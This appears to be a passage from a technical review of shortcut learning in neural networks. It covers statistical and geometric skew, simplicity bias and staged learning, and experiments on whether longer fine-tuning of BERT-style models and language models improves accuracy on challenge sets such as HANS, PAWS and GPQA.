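Their two-dimensional example shows the same thing in a small nonlinear network with 500 hidden units. The data are two classes of points shaped like interlocking crescents. When a straight line couldn't separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network classified the points by horizontal position alone, which left the boundary very close to the data. Training longer didn't produce a curved boundary, and neither did weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, or a different optimiser or architecture.

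The shift removed the counterexamples, which are the points that horizontal position alone gets wrong. The result matches the two-weight model without counterexamples.

Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy also tests their explanation. If a network stops learning because it is overconfident on examples it has already fitted, penalising confidence should let it learn other features. They replaced weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the network's outputs, a method they call spectral decoupling. With this penalty, the network in the crescent example learned the curved boundary.

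They also tried the method on photographs of celebrities, where the task is to tell blond from dark hair and gender is a shortcut. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. This supports the explanation, though the method needed four extra settings, which they chose to maximise worst-group performance.

Their experiment with coloured digits is harder to interpret. After 1,000 epochs of ordinary training, a network scored 24% on test images where the usual link between colour and label was reversed. Spectral decoupling raised this to 68%. But 25% of the training labels were randomly wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, while colour predicted it about 85% of the time. Colour was the more reliable feature in the training data, so starvation alone doesn't explain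 why the network relied on it.

When the researchers removed the digits and tested the same networks on the reversed colours alone, both scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour. The ordinary network was completely confident in these answers, but the one trained with spectral decoupling was not. Spectral decoupling apparently left the shortcut in place and led the network to learn the core feature as well.

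### Too few counterexamples, or too easy to memorise

Starvation is clearest when the shortcut and the core feature both fit all the data. When some examples contradict the shortcut, the two-weight model eventually recovers, but real networks often don't. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains this difference by separating two ways a correlation can distort training.

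They deliberately study tasks that should be easy. The core feature always determines the label, so a classifier does not need the shortcut. The shortcut takes only two values, and the two features occupy separate inputs. Given the label, the shortcut's value is also independent of the details of the core feature.

Statistical skew means that more training examples support the shortcut than contradict it. The two-weight model has only this problem. Early in training, all examples have about the same loss, so the first updates follow the average of the data and the model learns the correlation. Later gradients could undo this, but they are small by then.

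Nagarajan and colleagues prove how fast the effect fades for linear classifiers. They use the exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy when margins are large. Let *p* be the share of examples that support the shortcut, *B* its size, and *w*ₛ and **w**ᵢ the weights on the shortcut and the core inputs **x**ᵢ. Up to constant factors, the ratio of the two contributions, *w*ₛ*B*/|**w**ᵢ·**x**ᵢ|, lies between

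ln[(1 + *p*)/(1 + √(*p*(1 − *p*)))] / ln *t* and ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] / ln *t*.

Both bounds shrink like 1/ln *t*, which is the slow fading seen above. Both are zero when *p* = 0.5, so a balanced dataset produces no statistical skew. The upper bound is about seven times larger at *p* = 0.95 than at *p* = 0.6. Their proof also shows that, under the exponential loss, a shortcut weight that starts at zero never rises above ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/(2*B*), which is ln(19)/6, or about 0.49, in the two-weight model. Under cross-entropy, the shortcut weight reaches 0.79 early on and approaches 0.49 only in the long run.

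One experiment tested whether statistical skew affects real networks by changing only how often a shortcut agreed with the label. The control dataset contained two copies of the same set of images, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. The skewed dataset contained the same images, but with the agreeing copy duplicated until it outnumbered the other by 10 to 1. The duplicates add no new images, so they don't change which boundaries can separate the data.

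In one version the images were handwritten digits with an extra channel switched on or off, and in the other they were small photographs with a coloured line. In both versions, the networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the shortcut. The two training sets contained the same distinct images, so the difference must come from the repetition.

Geometric skew doesn't fade with further training, because it affects the boundary that training approaches in the limit. When a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on cross-entropy converges, under some conditions, to the maximum-margin classifier, which separates all examples by a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. Training never reaches this limit, but the direction of the weights keeps moving towards it.

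In the two-weight model, the maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight, because any weight on it would reduce the margin of either the ordinary examples or the counterexamples. This changes once the classifier can memorise.

For example, a training set might have 1,000 examples, each with a label *y* and a faint core feature equal to 0.05*y*. The shortcut equals *y* on 950 of them and −*y* on the other 50. Each example also has its own extra input, a private mark, which equals *y* for that example and zero for all others. The classifier can memorise an example by putting weight on its mark.

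The smallest possible sum of squared weights is 286 if the classifier ignores the shortcut and 129 if it can use it. The solution with the sum of 129 uses the shortcut for most examples and memorises the 50 counterexamples. Its weights are 6.46 on the core feature, 0.61 on the shortcut, 1.29 on the mark of each counterexample and 0.07 on each of the other marks.

All 1,000 training examples now have a margin of exactly 1, so nothing in the training results looks wrong. But a new counterexample has no trained mark. The core feature adds 0.32 to its margin and the shortcut subtracts 0.61, which leaves −0.29, so the classifier gets it wrong. Training longer doesn't help, because this is already the solution that infinite training leads to.

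Copying the 50 counterexamples many times doesn't help in the limit either, because each copy carries the same mark and the classifier has already fitted it. Replacing 150 of the ordinary examples with new counterexamples does help, because 200 distinct counterexamples are harder to memorise. The shortcut weight falls to 0.23, and the margin on a new counterexample rises to +0.39.

Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem describes this trade-off in general. Let **w**_all be the smallest weights that fit the whole training set by a margin of 1 without the shortcut, and **w**_min the smallest that fit only the counterexamples. The gap between their sizes is the geometric skew. If *κ* = ‖**w**_min‖/‖**w**_all‖ and the shortcut has size 1, then roughly

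1 − 2√*κ* ≤ *w*ₛ ≤ 1/*κ* − 1.

When there are hardly any counterexamples, *κ* is close to 0 and the shortcut weight is close to 1 or higher. Reversing the shortcut then lowers a margin of 1 to about −1. When the counterexamples are as hard to fit as the whole dataset, *κ* is close to 1 and the shortcut weight is close to 0.

The bounds give little information in between. The lower bound is positive only when *κ* is below 0.25. In the example with private marks, *κ* is 0.39, and the theorem places the shortcut weight between −0.26 and 1.54. Nagarajan and colleagues say the bounds are meant to be instructive and not numerically tight.

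Their argument also depends on the unexplained observation that larger datasets need larger weights to fit. They found this in linear classifiers trained on random features of digits and small photographs. The margin has no simple definition for neural networks, so there they measured how far the weights moved from their starting values, and this distance also grew with dataset size. They suspect this is because larger datasets contain more rare and difficult examples.

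More epochs help if the only problem is that counterexamples are outnumbered, although giving the counterexamples extra weight would help sooner. But if the network can easily memorise the counterexamples, more epochs move it towards a solution that keeps the shortcut. Training loss falls in both cases, so a falling loss does not distinguish them.

### Why one feature is easier than another

In the two-weight model the shortcut was easier simply because it was three times larger. Real shortcuts can be easier in other ways.

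*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as possible using that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the feature, it needs four.

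Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled the values of some features among the examples. The network did no better than guessing when they shuffled the simple feature, but its performance hardly changed when they shuffled all the complex ones.

In another dataset, the simple feature was uninformative on 10% of the examples, so a classifier using only that feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any single complex feature could reach 100%. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce in-distribution accuracy as well as accuracy on counterexamples.

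They found the same pattern with images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck below it. The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, much as in Murali and colleagues' paired images. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a reanalysis that breaks trained networks down into ranked components, finds that networks generally do pick up the vehicle, if the top-ranked components are taken as the most important features. Both findings can hold, since a network may represent a feature that has no effect on its answers.

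It is also unclear how often such extreme neglect occurs outside constructed data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in natural ones.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training set, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data in which they could set the two independently, and compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They counted any reliance on the shortcut beyond that classifier's as bias.

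Even when the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, networks could rely more on the shortcut if it was available enough, for instance if its signal was 64 times larger. Deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer were clearly biased, while linear ones were relatively unbiased.

The last finding is consistent with the two-weight model, which is linear, because that model strongly favours the larger feature only at first. In the long run, the shortcut contributes *Bb* = ½ ln(19), or about 1.47, to the model's score whatever its size *B*, although size determines how soon and how badly the model misclassifies counterexamples. Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that availability also affects the final solution in nonlinear networks, so one can't expect longer training to remove its influence.

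They support this with a theoretical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let *α* be the size of a feature's signal and *μ* a measure of how predictive the feature is. With two features, a linear network's output is equally sensitive to changes in the availability of either one, but a network with the common ReLU activation is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *αμ*. A feature that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, so the ReLU network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once its signal is more than about 1.24 times as large as the other's.

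The analysis doesn't show that this effect is large. It relies on several approximations, and the difference between the two features first appears in the ninth derivative of its measure. The evidence that availability matters in practice comes from the paper's experiments. Image classifiers favoured whichever of two objects covered more pixels. When the background was a shortcut for recognising birds, removing patches or colour from it improved accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings. This also happened in networks already trained on a large collection of photographs.

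Availability and predictivity may be harder to separate during training than these definitions suggest. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a shortcut's availability, measured in trained models, rises with its correlation with the label. When the bird dataset contained two shortcuts, models learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly, and the measure failed to flag the slower one. It would have the same difficulty with the late-learned shortcut that Shinoda and colleagues found in multiple-choice questions.

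### Learning in stages

The two-weight model changes smoothly, but deeper networks often learn in jumps. If the weights start very close to zero, gradient descent can stay for a long time near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero although the loss could still fall in some direction. It then escapes and approaches another saddle with a lower loss. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes how the loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops while the network's function becomes more complex.

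Each stage starts from the simplest change that reduces the loss. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) finds that the first escape from a saddle in deep nonlinear networks favours weight matrices of very low rank, which can represent only simple functions. If such a function fits the data, the loss falls to zero and learning ends. Otherwise, the network moves towards another saddle and adds complexity there. A 2026 paper by Zhang, Saxe and Latham, cited in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), proposes that these dynamics explain simplicity bias across architectures.

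In this account, as in the two-weight model, remaining errors drive further learning, but improvement can be invisible for a long time. A network on a plateau may seem to have finished learning when it is about to learn something new, and the only way to find out is to train it further. Researchers have proved such behaviour for linear networks and for some two-layer networks on particular data, but not for the whole training of deep networks.

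Some evidence suggests that a linear model is a reasonable guide to the early phase of ordinary training. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Kalimeris and colleagues found that a linear classifier can explain most of what a nonlinear network learns early on, and that the network learns more complex functions later.

### What may not hold for fine-tuned transformers

Most of these results concern linear models, very wide networks or image classifiers that start from random weights. Fine-tuning a transformer, the architecture behind BERT and current language models, differs from these settings in several ways.

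The two-weight model has fixed inputs, but fine-tuning changes a transformer's internal representations, so the core feature can become easier to use as training goes on. The proofs by Pezeshki and colleagues and Hermann and colleagues don't account for this, because they approximate the network as linear in its weights. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is accurate only for very wide networks, but all their experiments use networks whose representations change during training.

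The equations above assume plain gradient descent over the whole dataset, but transformers are usually fine-tuned with Adam, which rescales the update to each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. A shortcut that is learned first only because its gradients are larger might lose part of its advantage under Adam. However, Adam didn't prevent starvation in the crescent example, so we can't assume that it will elsewhere.

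Core features in natural data also rarely determine the labels fully, because some sentence pairs are ambiguous and some labels are wrong. In that case the shortcut carries useful extra information, and even the best classifier for the training distribution will use it. Mislabelled examples can also look like counterexamples to the shortcut, and fitting them teaches the network nothing about the core feature.

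Memorisation is a particular concern in fine-tuning, where a network with hundreds of millions of weights may see only a few hundred counterexamples. Geometric skew should be strong in this setting. However, the theory measures how hard it is to memorise examples by the size of the weights required, starting from zero. For a pretrained network, the relevant measure is how much the existing weights must change, and pretraining may have made the change needed to learn the general rule smaller than the change needed to memorise the counterexamples.

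The starting point could reverse the order of learning. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks preferred whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to decode with a linear classifier before training. In a pretrained transformer, which feature is easier to decode depends on what the model learned in pretraining. We can represent a better starting point in the two-weight model by tripling the core feature, so that it equals 3*y*. The shortcut is still right on 95% of examples and still gains weight at first, but the margin on counterexamples now rises from the first step, and the model never gets one wrong.

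## Longer training of classifiers and the role of counterexamples

Training for more epochs should raise challenge-set accuracy if a network fits its counterexamples by learning the core feature, but not if it memorises them. The claim about longer fine-tuning rests on experiments Tu and colleagues ran in 2020, so the figures come from older models.

### Twenty epochs instead of three

Tu and colleagues studied two tasks. The first was natural language inference, with MNLI for training and HANS as the challenge set. The second was deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, with Quora Question Pairs (QQP) for training and PAWS as the challenge set. QQP has 364,000 pairs, and questions in it that are made of the same words are nearly always paraphrases. PAWS has 677 pairs with high word overlap, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be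 smart?"

Every model was fine-tuned for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the checkpoint with the best in-distribution accuracy was kept. Each run was repeated with five random seeds, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. The table gives average accuracies in per cent, with earlier papers' results for BERT-base in the first row.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
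|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, earlier papers | 84.0 | 53.8 | 90.5 | 33.5 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |

BERT-base's in-distribution accuracy levelled off around the third epoch on both tasks, but its challenge-set accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Its overall accuracy on HANS rose from 53.8% to 62.5%. If the model gets 98% of examples right in the half of HANS where the shortcut works, its accuracy on the half where the shortcut fails rose from about 10% to 27%.

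To explain the delay, the researchers tracked the MNLI pairs in which the premise contains at least 80% of the hypothesis's words but does not entail it. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, much longer than the average loss did. Accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind rose until about epoch 10, while accuracy on all held-out pairs stopped rising around epoch 5.

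The held-out pairs are ordinary MNLI sentences, so the improvement isn't confined to the artificial templates of HANS. The model had never trained on these pairs, so it can't have got them right by memorising them. After epoch 10, the training loss on counterexamples was still falling, but accuracy on the held-out ones had stopped improving. The later epochs therefore fitted the training pairs more closely without any visible gain in generalisation.

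### Removing the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues counted 727 MNLI training pairs that are not entailments although every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. That is less than 0.2% of the data. (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.)

To test whether the models depend on such pairs, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those with the most word overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others.

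This result limits the claim about longer training. Most of the models still failed on HANS after 20 epochs when the data contained too few counterexamples. The two-weight model behaves the same way when every training example supports the shortcut.

The experiment doesn't show that the 727 pairs alone make the difference. The 6.4% removed is about 25,000 pairs, roughly 35 times as many, and most have at least one hypothesis word that is missing from the premise. Removing them also makes word overlap a more reliable sign of entailment. Random removal leaves this correlation unchanged, so it doesn't control for the effect. The models may have failed because they lost informative examples, because the shortcut became more reliable, or both.

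### Why the gain on PAWS was small

BERT-base improved only from 33.5% to 36.1% on PAWS and still scored lower than the same network without pretraining. This is probably partly because QQP contains few pairs that resemble the PAWS counterexamples. Tu and colleagues found only 247.

PAWS is also harder to learn. When the researchers trained models directly on 11,990 examples from one of the challenge sets, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. HANS comes from a few templates, while PAWS consists of reworded real sentences, which are longer (20.7 words on average, compared with 9.2 in HANS) and have more complex grammar. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base both did worse on the longer and more complex PAWS pairs.

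The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard the core feature is to learn. If thousands of PAWS examples aren't enough for reliable performance, repeating 247 similar pairs for 20 epochs is unlikely to be enough. In terms of geometric skew, it may be easier for a network to memorise those pairs than to fit them with a general rule.

### Training on several datasets at once

Tu and colleagues then tried multi-task training, in which one model learns from several datasets at once. The datasets share the pretrained network, but each has its own classification layer. For the paraphrase task, they added MNLI, HANS and the older inference dataset SNLI. For MNLI, they added SNLI, QQP and about 60,000 PAWS pairs.

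On PAWS, this raised BERT-base from 36.1% to 45.9% and RoBERTa-base from 42.6% to 51.7%. On HANS, BERT-base rose from 62.5% to 68.2%, but RoBERTa-base did not improve (74.1% before and 72.8% after). In-distribution accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

Leaving HANS out of the paraphrase training lowered the PAWS score by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. This suggests that the gain did not come mainly from the added challenge data discouraging the overlap shortcut.

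The most informative test removed counterexamples from either QQP or MNLI during multi-task training:

| Training pairs removed | BERT-base accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 38.2% |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 44.3% |
| 727 counterexamples from MNLI | 44.3% |
| 727 random pairs from MNLI | 45.0% |

Removing 228 pairs, or 0.06% of QQP, eliminated most of the gain. The extra datasets apparently helped the model generalise from the few counterexamples in QQP itself. This is better evidence for the role of counterexamples than the first removal experiment, because the change to the data is so small.

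The size of the multi-task gain is less certain. In multi-task training, each batch contained 16 examples from the main dataset instead of 32, so one pass over that dataset took twice as many updates. Some of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning could come from the extra updates. The comparison between removing counterexamples and removing random pairs doesn't have this problem, because both conditions used multi-task training.

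### How much of the gain comes from longer training

The earlier HANS score of 53.8% comes from another group's paper, so it isn't a controlled baseline. The 100 BERT-base models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned for three epochs provide a better one. Averaging their scores over the six equal parts of HANS gives about 57%, which reduces the apparent benefit of longer training from 8.7 points to about 6.

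Besides the broad overlap shortcut, HANS tests two narrower versions, which require the hypothesis to be an unbroken stretch of the premise (a subsequence) or a complete grammatical unit within it (a constituent). Comparing the three separately shows where the gain lies:

| Part of HANS | Three epochs, mean of 100 runs | Up to 20 epochs, mean of 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping words | 62% | 75.8% |
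| Subsequence | 52% | 52.7% |
| Constituent | 56% | 59.1% |

Nearly all the improvement is in the first row. According to Tu and colleagues, 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI are also of this kind, which leaves only about 110 for the other two. Longer training thus seems to have helped mainly where the data contained counterexamples, as their explanation predicts. The two groups used different software, however, so the comparison is suggestive but not controlled.

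Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the 14-point difference alone, although they are also largest in the first row. Among the 100 three-epoch models, accuracy on the pairs in that row where the shortcut fails ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The models hardly varied on the pairs where the shortcut works, so the standard deviation for the whole row is about 6 points. An average of five runs would therefore typically vary by less than 3 points.

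Tu and colleagues give the standard deviation of their 62.5% score as 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another. The larger figure is more plausible because the scores on the three parts of HANS have standard deviations of 4.9, 4.8 and 1.2 points.

The epoch-by-epoch curves avoid comparing results across research groups, but a model at epoch 3 of a 20-epoch run may differ from one at the end of a three-epoch run because of the learning-rate schedule. Isolating the effect of run length would require training separate three-, ten- and twenty-epoch models with the same software and many seeds.

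### Why challenge scores vary so much

In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models with ten seeds each and tested them throughout training. Accuracy on MNLI followed a smooth curve, while accuracy on HANS fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. Within a run, the two accuracies were only weakly correlated.

The reason is that similar test examples tend to change together. If *c*ᵢ is 1 when the model gets example *i* right and 0 otherwise, the variance of its accuracy over *n* examples is

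Var(accuracy) = (1/*n*²) [ Σᵢ Var(*c*ᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ) ].

The first sum measures how unstable the individual answers are, and the second measures how much they change together. Zhou and colleagues found that the second sum accounts for most of the instability.

The results from McCoy and colleagues show roughly how large this effect is. HANS contains 5,000 pairs in which the words overlap but the broad shortcut fails. If a model had an independent 28% chance of getting each pair right, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The actual standard deviation was 12 points. More sentences from the same templates would hardly reduce this variation, but more seeds would make the average more reliable.

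Some differences between runs may also persist when training continues. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues divided the same 100 models into those that handled overlap relatively well and those that relied on the shortcut. The two groups lay in separate loss basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. A model in the shortcut basin might stay there however long it trains, at least if its updates are small. Nobody trained these models beyond three epochs, so the results don't show whether any would have left that basin.

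### Small datasets and failed runs

Longer fine-tuning can also help for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. On a small dataset, three epochs may give the model too few updates to learn the task at all.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, compared three epochs with longer training for BERT-large. They used eight datasets cut down to 1,000 examples, on which three epochs took only 96 updates, and four complete datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples each. For the longer runs, they chose the number of updates, up to 3,200, by validation accuracy. Their results include:

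| Training data | Three epochs | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, 1,000 examples | 52.2 | 67.5 |
| QQP, 1,000 examples | 74.0 | 77.4 |
| RTE (entailment), full dataset | 69.5 | 72.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrases), full dataset | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| CoLA (grammaticality), full dataset | 63.0 | 62.4 |

The scores use each dataset's usual measure, so they are comparable only within a row. Longer training helped most on the smallest datasets and made no clear difference on the full MRPC and CoLA datasets.

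Better starting weights could replace much of the extra training. When the researchers gave some of BERT's top layers new random weights before fine-tuning, the MNLI score after three epochs rose from 52.2% to 66.4%. They suggest that these layers had become too specialised for the pretraining task.

They also identified a problem with the optimiser. Adam keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares, both of which start at zero, and it normally corrects for the resulting bias. A version in common use for BERT omitted the correction, which multiplies the size of update number *t* by

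(1 − 0.9^*t*) / √(1 − 0.999^*t*).

This factor is about 6.5 at the tenth update, 2.2 at update 234 and 1.03 at update 3,000. Three epochs on RTE take roughly 234 updates with batches of 32, so every update is more than twice the intended size. In 50 such runs without the correction, 48% ended with an accuracy below 55%, which is close to guessing. Three epochs on MNLI take about 36,800 updates, and nearly all of them come after the error has faded. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the correction makes no difference to performance on the full MNLI, but they didn't test on HANS.

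Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, came to similar conclusions. In failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers almost vanished, and the training loss stayed at the level of guessing. Small datasets made failures more common, mainly because they meant fewer updates. When the researchers trained on 1,000 examples for the number of updates normally used with the full dataset, the failures almost disappeared.

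"On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT: Misconceptions, Explanations, and Strong Baselines" recommends training for 20 epochs on small datasets, using Adam with bias correction. Compared with the usual three epochs without bias correction, this raised BERT-large's average score on CoLA from 45.6 to 62.1 over 25 seeds. The best run improved only from 64.6 to 65.3, so most of the benefit came from avoiding very bad runs. On RTE, accuracy on held-out data didn't fall even when the training loss was as low as 10⁻⁵.

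Tu and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' result as similar to their own, but the two improvements probably have different causes. In-distribution accuracy on MNLI levels off within three epochs, so the model isn't failing to learn the task. BERT-base is also less prone to unstable runs than BERT-large. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each on MRPC, in which the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. BERT-base's gain on HANS is therefore unlikely to come from rescuing failed runs.

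The learning rate could still explain part of that gain. Mosbach and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of epochs together but, like Zhang and colleagues, measured only in-distribution accuracy. Neither study shows whether a different learning rate would have given the same HANS score in three epochs.

### A late switch from word order to grammar

Language models trained from scratch can change their behaviour even later. In grokking, first observed on small arithmetic tasks, a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, looked for a similar effect in grammar.

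One of their tasks was to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the right question. That rule fails on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Moving the first auxiliary is the shortcut, and the core feature is which auxiliary belongs to the main clause. Moving the main clause's auxiliary and moving the first one both gave the right answer on every training example. The challenge set contained only sentences on which the two rules give different answers.

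A second task was to change verbs from past to present tense. The shortcut there was to make the verb agree with the nearest noun instead of its subject.

Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 updates, using ten seeds for each depth. With the best depth, average challenge-set accuracy rose from under 40% to nearly 90% on questions and from under 50% to nearly 80% on tense. The lower figures are from the point at which early stopping based on in-distribution accuracy would have ended training. Earlier studies had stopped there and concluded that transformers don't learn the grammatical rules.

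With more training, most runs of intermediate depth made the switch, but the shallowest and deepest models rarely or never did. Murty and colleagues compared several internal properties of the networks to find out why. Weight size and the concentration of attention on a few words increased in all of them, but the internal computations of the successful depth most closely resembled a tree that combines words into phrases.

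These results seem to contradict the two-weight model, in which a network never abandons the shortcut without counterexamples. But a language model's loss covers every word in the training text, not just the answers to the questions, so the model may still be making errors on other words that the shortcut can't fix. Ahuja and colleagues (2024) report that models learned the grammatical rule only when trained on this kind of next-word prediction.

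### Training data that prevent the switch

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) investigated which parts of the training data matter. The question dataset also includes statements that the model only has to repeat. Some are centre-embedded, where a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Others are right-branching, with any extra clause at the end.

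The researchers kept all the training questions and varied only the statements, using 50 seeds and 300,000 updates per run. All the models reached 100% in-distribution accuracy. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 models learned the grammatical rule. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured it.

Centre-embedded statements penalise reliance on nearby words, although they aren't strictly counterexamples because they don't show the model how to form a question. After "the dog that the cats like", the next verb has to agree with "dog", even though "cats" is closer. A model that learns to track the subject to predict such verbs can also use that ability to form questions.

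On the tense task, Qin and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded sentences while keeping the dataset size fixed. When 5% of sentences were centre-embedded, most models scored below chance on right-branching test sentences and around chance on centre-embedded ones. By the time the share reached 50%, most models succeeded on both.

Mixing the two kinds of statement made many runs unstable. Their challenge-set accuracy swung up and down while their in-distribution accuracy stayed the same. To measure these swings, the researchers tested each model every 2,000 updates and averaged the absolute changes in challenge-set accuracy. The stable runs all ended at either 0% or 100%, even when they had trained on the same mixture.

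This complicates the earlier finding that performance improves late in training. Murty and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy eventually crossed 80%, which could include runs that later fell back. An average over ten seeds can also rise smoothly while individual runs swing between the two rules. Qin and colleagues argue that the delayed switch happens only when parts of the training data favour different rules, and that otherwise the model learns one rule almost immediately and keeps it.

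The variety of the sentences also mattered. Qin and colleagues measured it by counting the distinct grammatical structures among the statements. When all the statements were centre-embedded, models trained on fewer than five structures were stable but applied the grammatical rule only to structures they had seen. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 structures. With at least 50, models reliably learned the general rule.

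However, when 99% of the statements were right-branching, more variety in the remaining 1% led models to settle on the word-order rule instead of the grammatical one.

These experiments used artificial sentences, and Qin and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of only 72 words. Pretraining exposes a model to a great deal of centre-embedded text, so the model may start fine-tuning with much of the necessary grammar. Fine-tuning would then mainly have to teach it to use that grammar for the new task, which could explain how BERT benefited from a few hundred counterexamples within ten epochs.

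## Longer fine-tuning of language models on reasoning examples

The gains that Tu and colleagues found depended on a few hundred counterexamples in the training data. Nobody knows which examples would have the same effect for language models trained on long chains of thought. Researchers have instead tracked how accuracy and answer length change during training, and how the results depend on the data, the schedule and the model.

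### A fall and then a recovery

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned base models, which are pretrained but have not learned to follow instructions. Their training set contained 20,480 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote a long chain of thought and an answer for each problem, and the researchers kept only responses with a correct answer. Training lasted eight epochs, or 640 updates of 256 examples each.

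The main model was Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, its accuracy rose from 44.1% before fine-tuning (41.8% in the appendix) to 63.3% afterwards. The training data contained no science questions, so the gain is out-of-domain.

Performance did not improve steadily. The table shows averages over three runs. MATH500 is the in-domain test, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

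| Updates | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Mean length of GPQA answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
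| 640 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

All four scores fell within the first quarter of the first epoch, while the answers became more than 20 times longer. The mathematics score recovered almost at once, but the instruction-following score took more than two epochs to return to its starting level. Researchers who stopped after one epoch would have concluded that training on mathematics helps science a little and harms instruction following.

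Ren and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies made this mistake. They trained a separate model for one epoch, following the short protocol of one such study, and it scored 44.6% on science and 54.3% on instruction following. Those scores are close to the table's scores after 80 updates, so the learning-rate schedule explains little of the difference between one epoch and eight.

The schedule affects the early fall. Training began with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rose gradually over the first 10% of updates. Doubling the run to 16 epochs also doubled the warm-up, and the science score was then never more than three points below the base model's at the tested checkpoints. Instruction following still fell to about 41%. The researchers tested the model after 20 and 40 updates, so they could have missed a brief fall in between.

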